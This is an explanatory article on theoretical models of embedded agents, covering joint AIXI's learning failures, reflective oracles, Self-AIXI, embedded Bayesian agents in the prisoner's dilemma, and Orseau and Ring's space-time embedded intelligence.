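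Using logical proofs does not easily solve the problem. Suppose the agent searches for a proof that taking the $5 gives more money than taking the $10. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. If it takes the $5, the statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true, because in logic any "if" statement with a false condition is true. Finding a proof of the comparison would therefore make the comparison true. By Löb's theorem, this is enough for a proof to exist, so an agent that searches for long enough takes the $5. Joint AIXI avoids the division by zero because its prior gives every finite history a positive probability.

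Joint AIXI can still fail to learn a very simple world, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step and receives that number as its reward. Ordinary AIXI quickly learns to predict the reward, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the reward will match the action. The probability its prior gives to the whole series of rewards shrinks to zero. For example, if it gave each reward a probability of 0.9, that probability would fall below 1% after 44 steps.

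The sequences that cause this are incomputable. For a computable sequence, the prior would eventually learn to predict both the actions and the rewards. Wyeth and Hutter's proof lets an adversary pick the actions and uses an earlier theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about predicting selected bits.

Rescaling the probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1 fixes the failure. On every such sequence, the rescaled probability of the correct reward approaches 1. The wrong reward's probability must therefore become negligible compared with the correct one's, and the original prediction stays low because some probability is assigned to neither. For example, if the prior gives the correct reward 0.7 and the wrong one 0.001, the remaining 0.299 is missing, and rescaling raises 0.7 to 0.9986. If missing probability is interpreted as the chance of death, the agent without rescaling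 would keep expecting to die in a harmless world.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the repair works in all deterministic environments that a program can simulate. They doubt that it extends to environments with chance events, but the question is open. Nobody knows how joint AIXI would behave if it chose its own actions, either. Its policy might never produce one of the troublesome sequences, so the failure under an adversary doesn't show that the agent would act badly.

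### Agents that can include themselves

Joint AIXI has trouble partly because its own behaviour is not among the hypotheses it considers. AIXI is harder to compute than any of those hypotheses. Adding hypotheses that are harder to compute would normally make the agent even harder to compute, so its behaviour would still not be among them.

Reflective oracles, which can also give AIQI its grain of truth, break this cycle. A typical question for such an oracle is whether a program that consults it prints 1 with probability above one half. A program could try to defeat the oracle by asking about itself and doing the opposite of the answer. The oracle then answers yes or no with equal probability, so the program prints 1 exactly half the time and neither answer is wrong.

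If all of AIXI's hypotheses can consult the reflective oracle, AIXI can consult it too, and its own behaviour is then among the hypotheses it considers. Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein developed this idea in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) and showed that some reflective oracles are limit computable. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach.

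The approach still gives the agent unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat a chance to improve itself. There is also more than one reflective oracle, and no accepted way to choose among them. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the method to a wide class of games with several players, who eventually come close to an equilibrium in which none could gain much by changing strategy. But all the players must use the same oracle, an assumption the paper describes as hard to justify. It suggests that the assumption may suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

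*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that Self-AIXI predicts its own future behaviour and uses that prediction to choose the best present action, without searching through every possible plan. In the two-step example, Self-AIXI goes Right only if it gives itself a probability above 0.72 of choosing well at the second step. As it sees itself making better choices, its predictions improve, and it can choose more ambitious plans.

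The method can also leave the agent with a wrong prediction about itself that it never corrects. If Self-AIXI initially expects to choose badly after going Right, it goes Left and may never find out that it would have chosen well. *A Model-Free Universal AI* argues that the original proof that Self-AIXI eventually acts optimally relies on unjustified assumptions. It proposes adding AIQI's occasional random actions, which allows a guarantee like AIQI's without those assumptions.

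Self-AIXI is only partly embedded because it keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it learns nothing about the world from learning how it behaves. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes this separation by introducing embedded Bayesian agents. Each of their hypotheses is a universe that includes the agent, its learning and everything around it. The universal version of these agents favours universes with short programs and uses reflective oracles to ensure that the true universe is among its hypotheses.

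Because such an agent favors short programs, it expects other agents to resemble it. A program can describe two similar agents with much of the same code, so a universe containing them has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. The agent's own choice is then evidence about what the other will do.

This matters in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose whether to cooperate. Suppose each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a higher reward whatever the other player does, so an agent that considers only the effects of its action defects. Now suppose the agent thinks the other player will make the same choice with probability *s*, whichever choice that is. The expected reward is 0.6 × *s* for cooperating and 0.2 × *s* + (1 − *s*) for defecting, so the agent cooperates if *s*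 is above about 0.71. Two identical copies would both cooperate and get 0.6 each instead of 0.2.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that its agents come close to an equilibrium in which each responds optimally to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the others are. Whether an agent should act on such beliefs remains controversial. The reasoning that makes twins cooperate also makes joint AIXI go Right in a world where going Right has no effect. The universal agents rely on an oracle, so the theory doesn't cover the time their own calculations would take or the heat those calculations would produce.

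### Agents that their world computes

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), go further and let the environment do all the computing. They begin with an agent whose code and memory lie in the environment, which can change both, while a separate machine still runs the code. In the full version, they remove the separate machine. The agent starts as a string of at most *l* bits, and from then on the laws of its world determine what happens to it. Writing π_1 for the starting bits and π_t for their state at step *t*, the value is

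$$V(\pi_{1:t-1})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{1:t-1})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

Here ρ gives the probability of each next state, *u* is the utility of the history so far, and γ_t is the weight of step *t*. The value is still a weighted sum over the future, but the formula only averages over outcomes, whereas AIXI's equation alternates between averaging and taking a maximum over actions. The designer makes the only choice at the beginning, by picking the starting bits with the highest value. Those bits can contain a program that responds to its surroundings, but the world determines how long it runs and whether it survives.

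Orseau and Ring give an example in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The agent is a square of cells, and its utility is 1 at each step while a particular pattern inside it, which they call its heart, stays intact. Small moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart. A square of 5 by 5 cells has about 34 million possible starting states, and the best one keeps the heart intact for the longest expected time. With a larger square, the best agent might detect gliders and avoid them.

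The boundary between agent and world can blur after the first step, and the heart may drift away from its original cells. Orseau and Ring see this as an advantage because they can then ask formally what an agent is and when it dies. Their framework also needs no separate theory of how an agent should reason about itself. The designer compares starting programs by how well they do, and the best one reasons about itself as much as is useful.

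Finding that program requires a good ρ, which means knowing a great deal about the universe. Soares objects that the formula takes the beliefs in ρ as given, so it offers little guidance on how an embedded agent should form them. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the formula seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions. Orseau and Ring themselves acknowledge that no one knows much about the right ρ.

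Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, use a similar world to study learning with limited memory. Their agent is a small machine that its environment simulates, so the environment is always larger than the agent, however large the agent grows. They replace reward with a measure of how far the agent keeps developing behaviour that is complex but predictable from its past. By this measure, an agent that stops learning always does worse than it could. In their experiments, standard deep neural networks struggled to keep adapting, while simpler networks with only linear layers adapted better as they grew.
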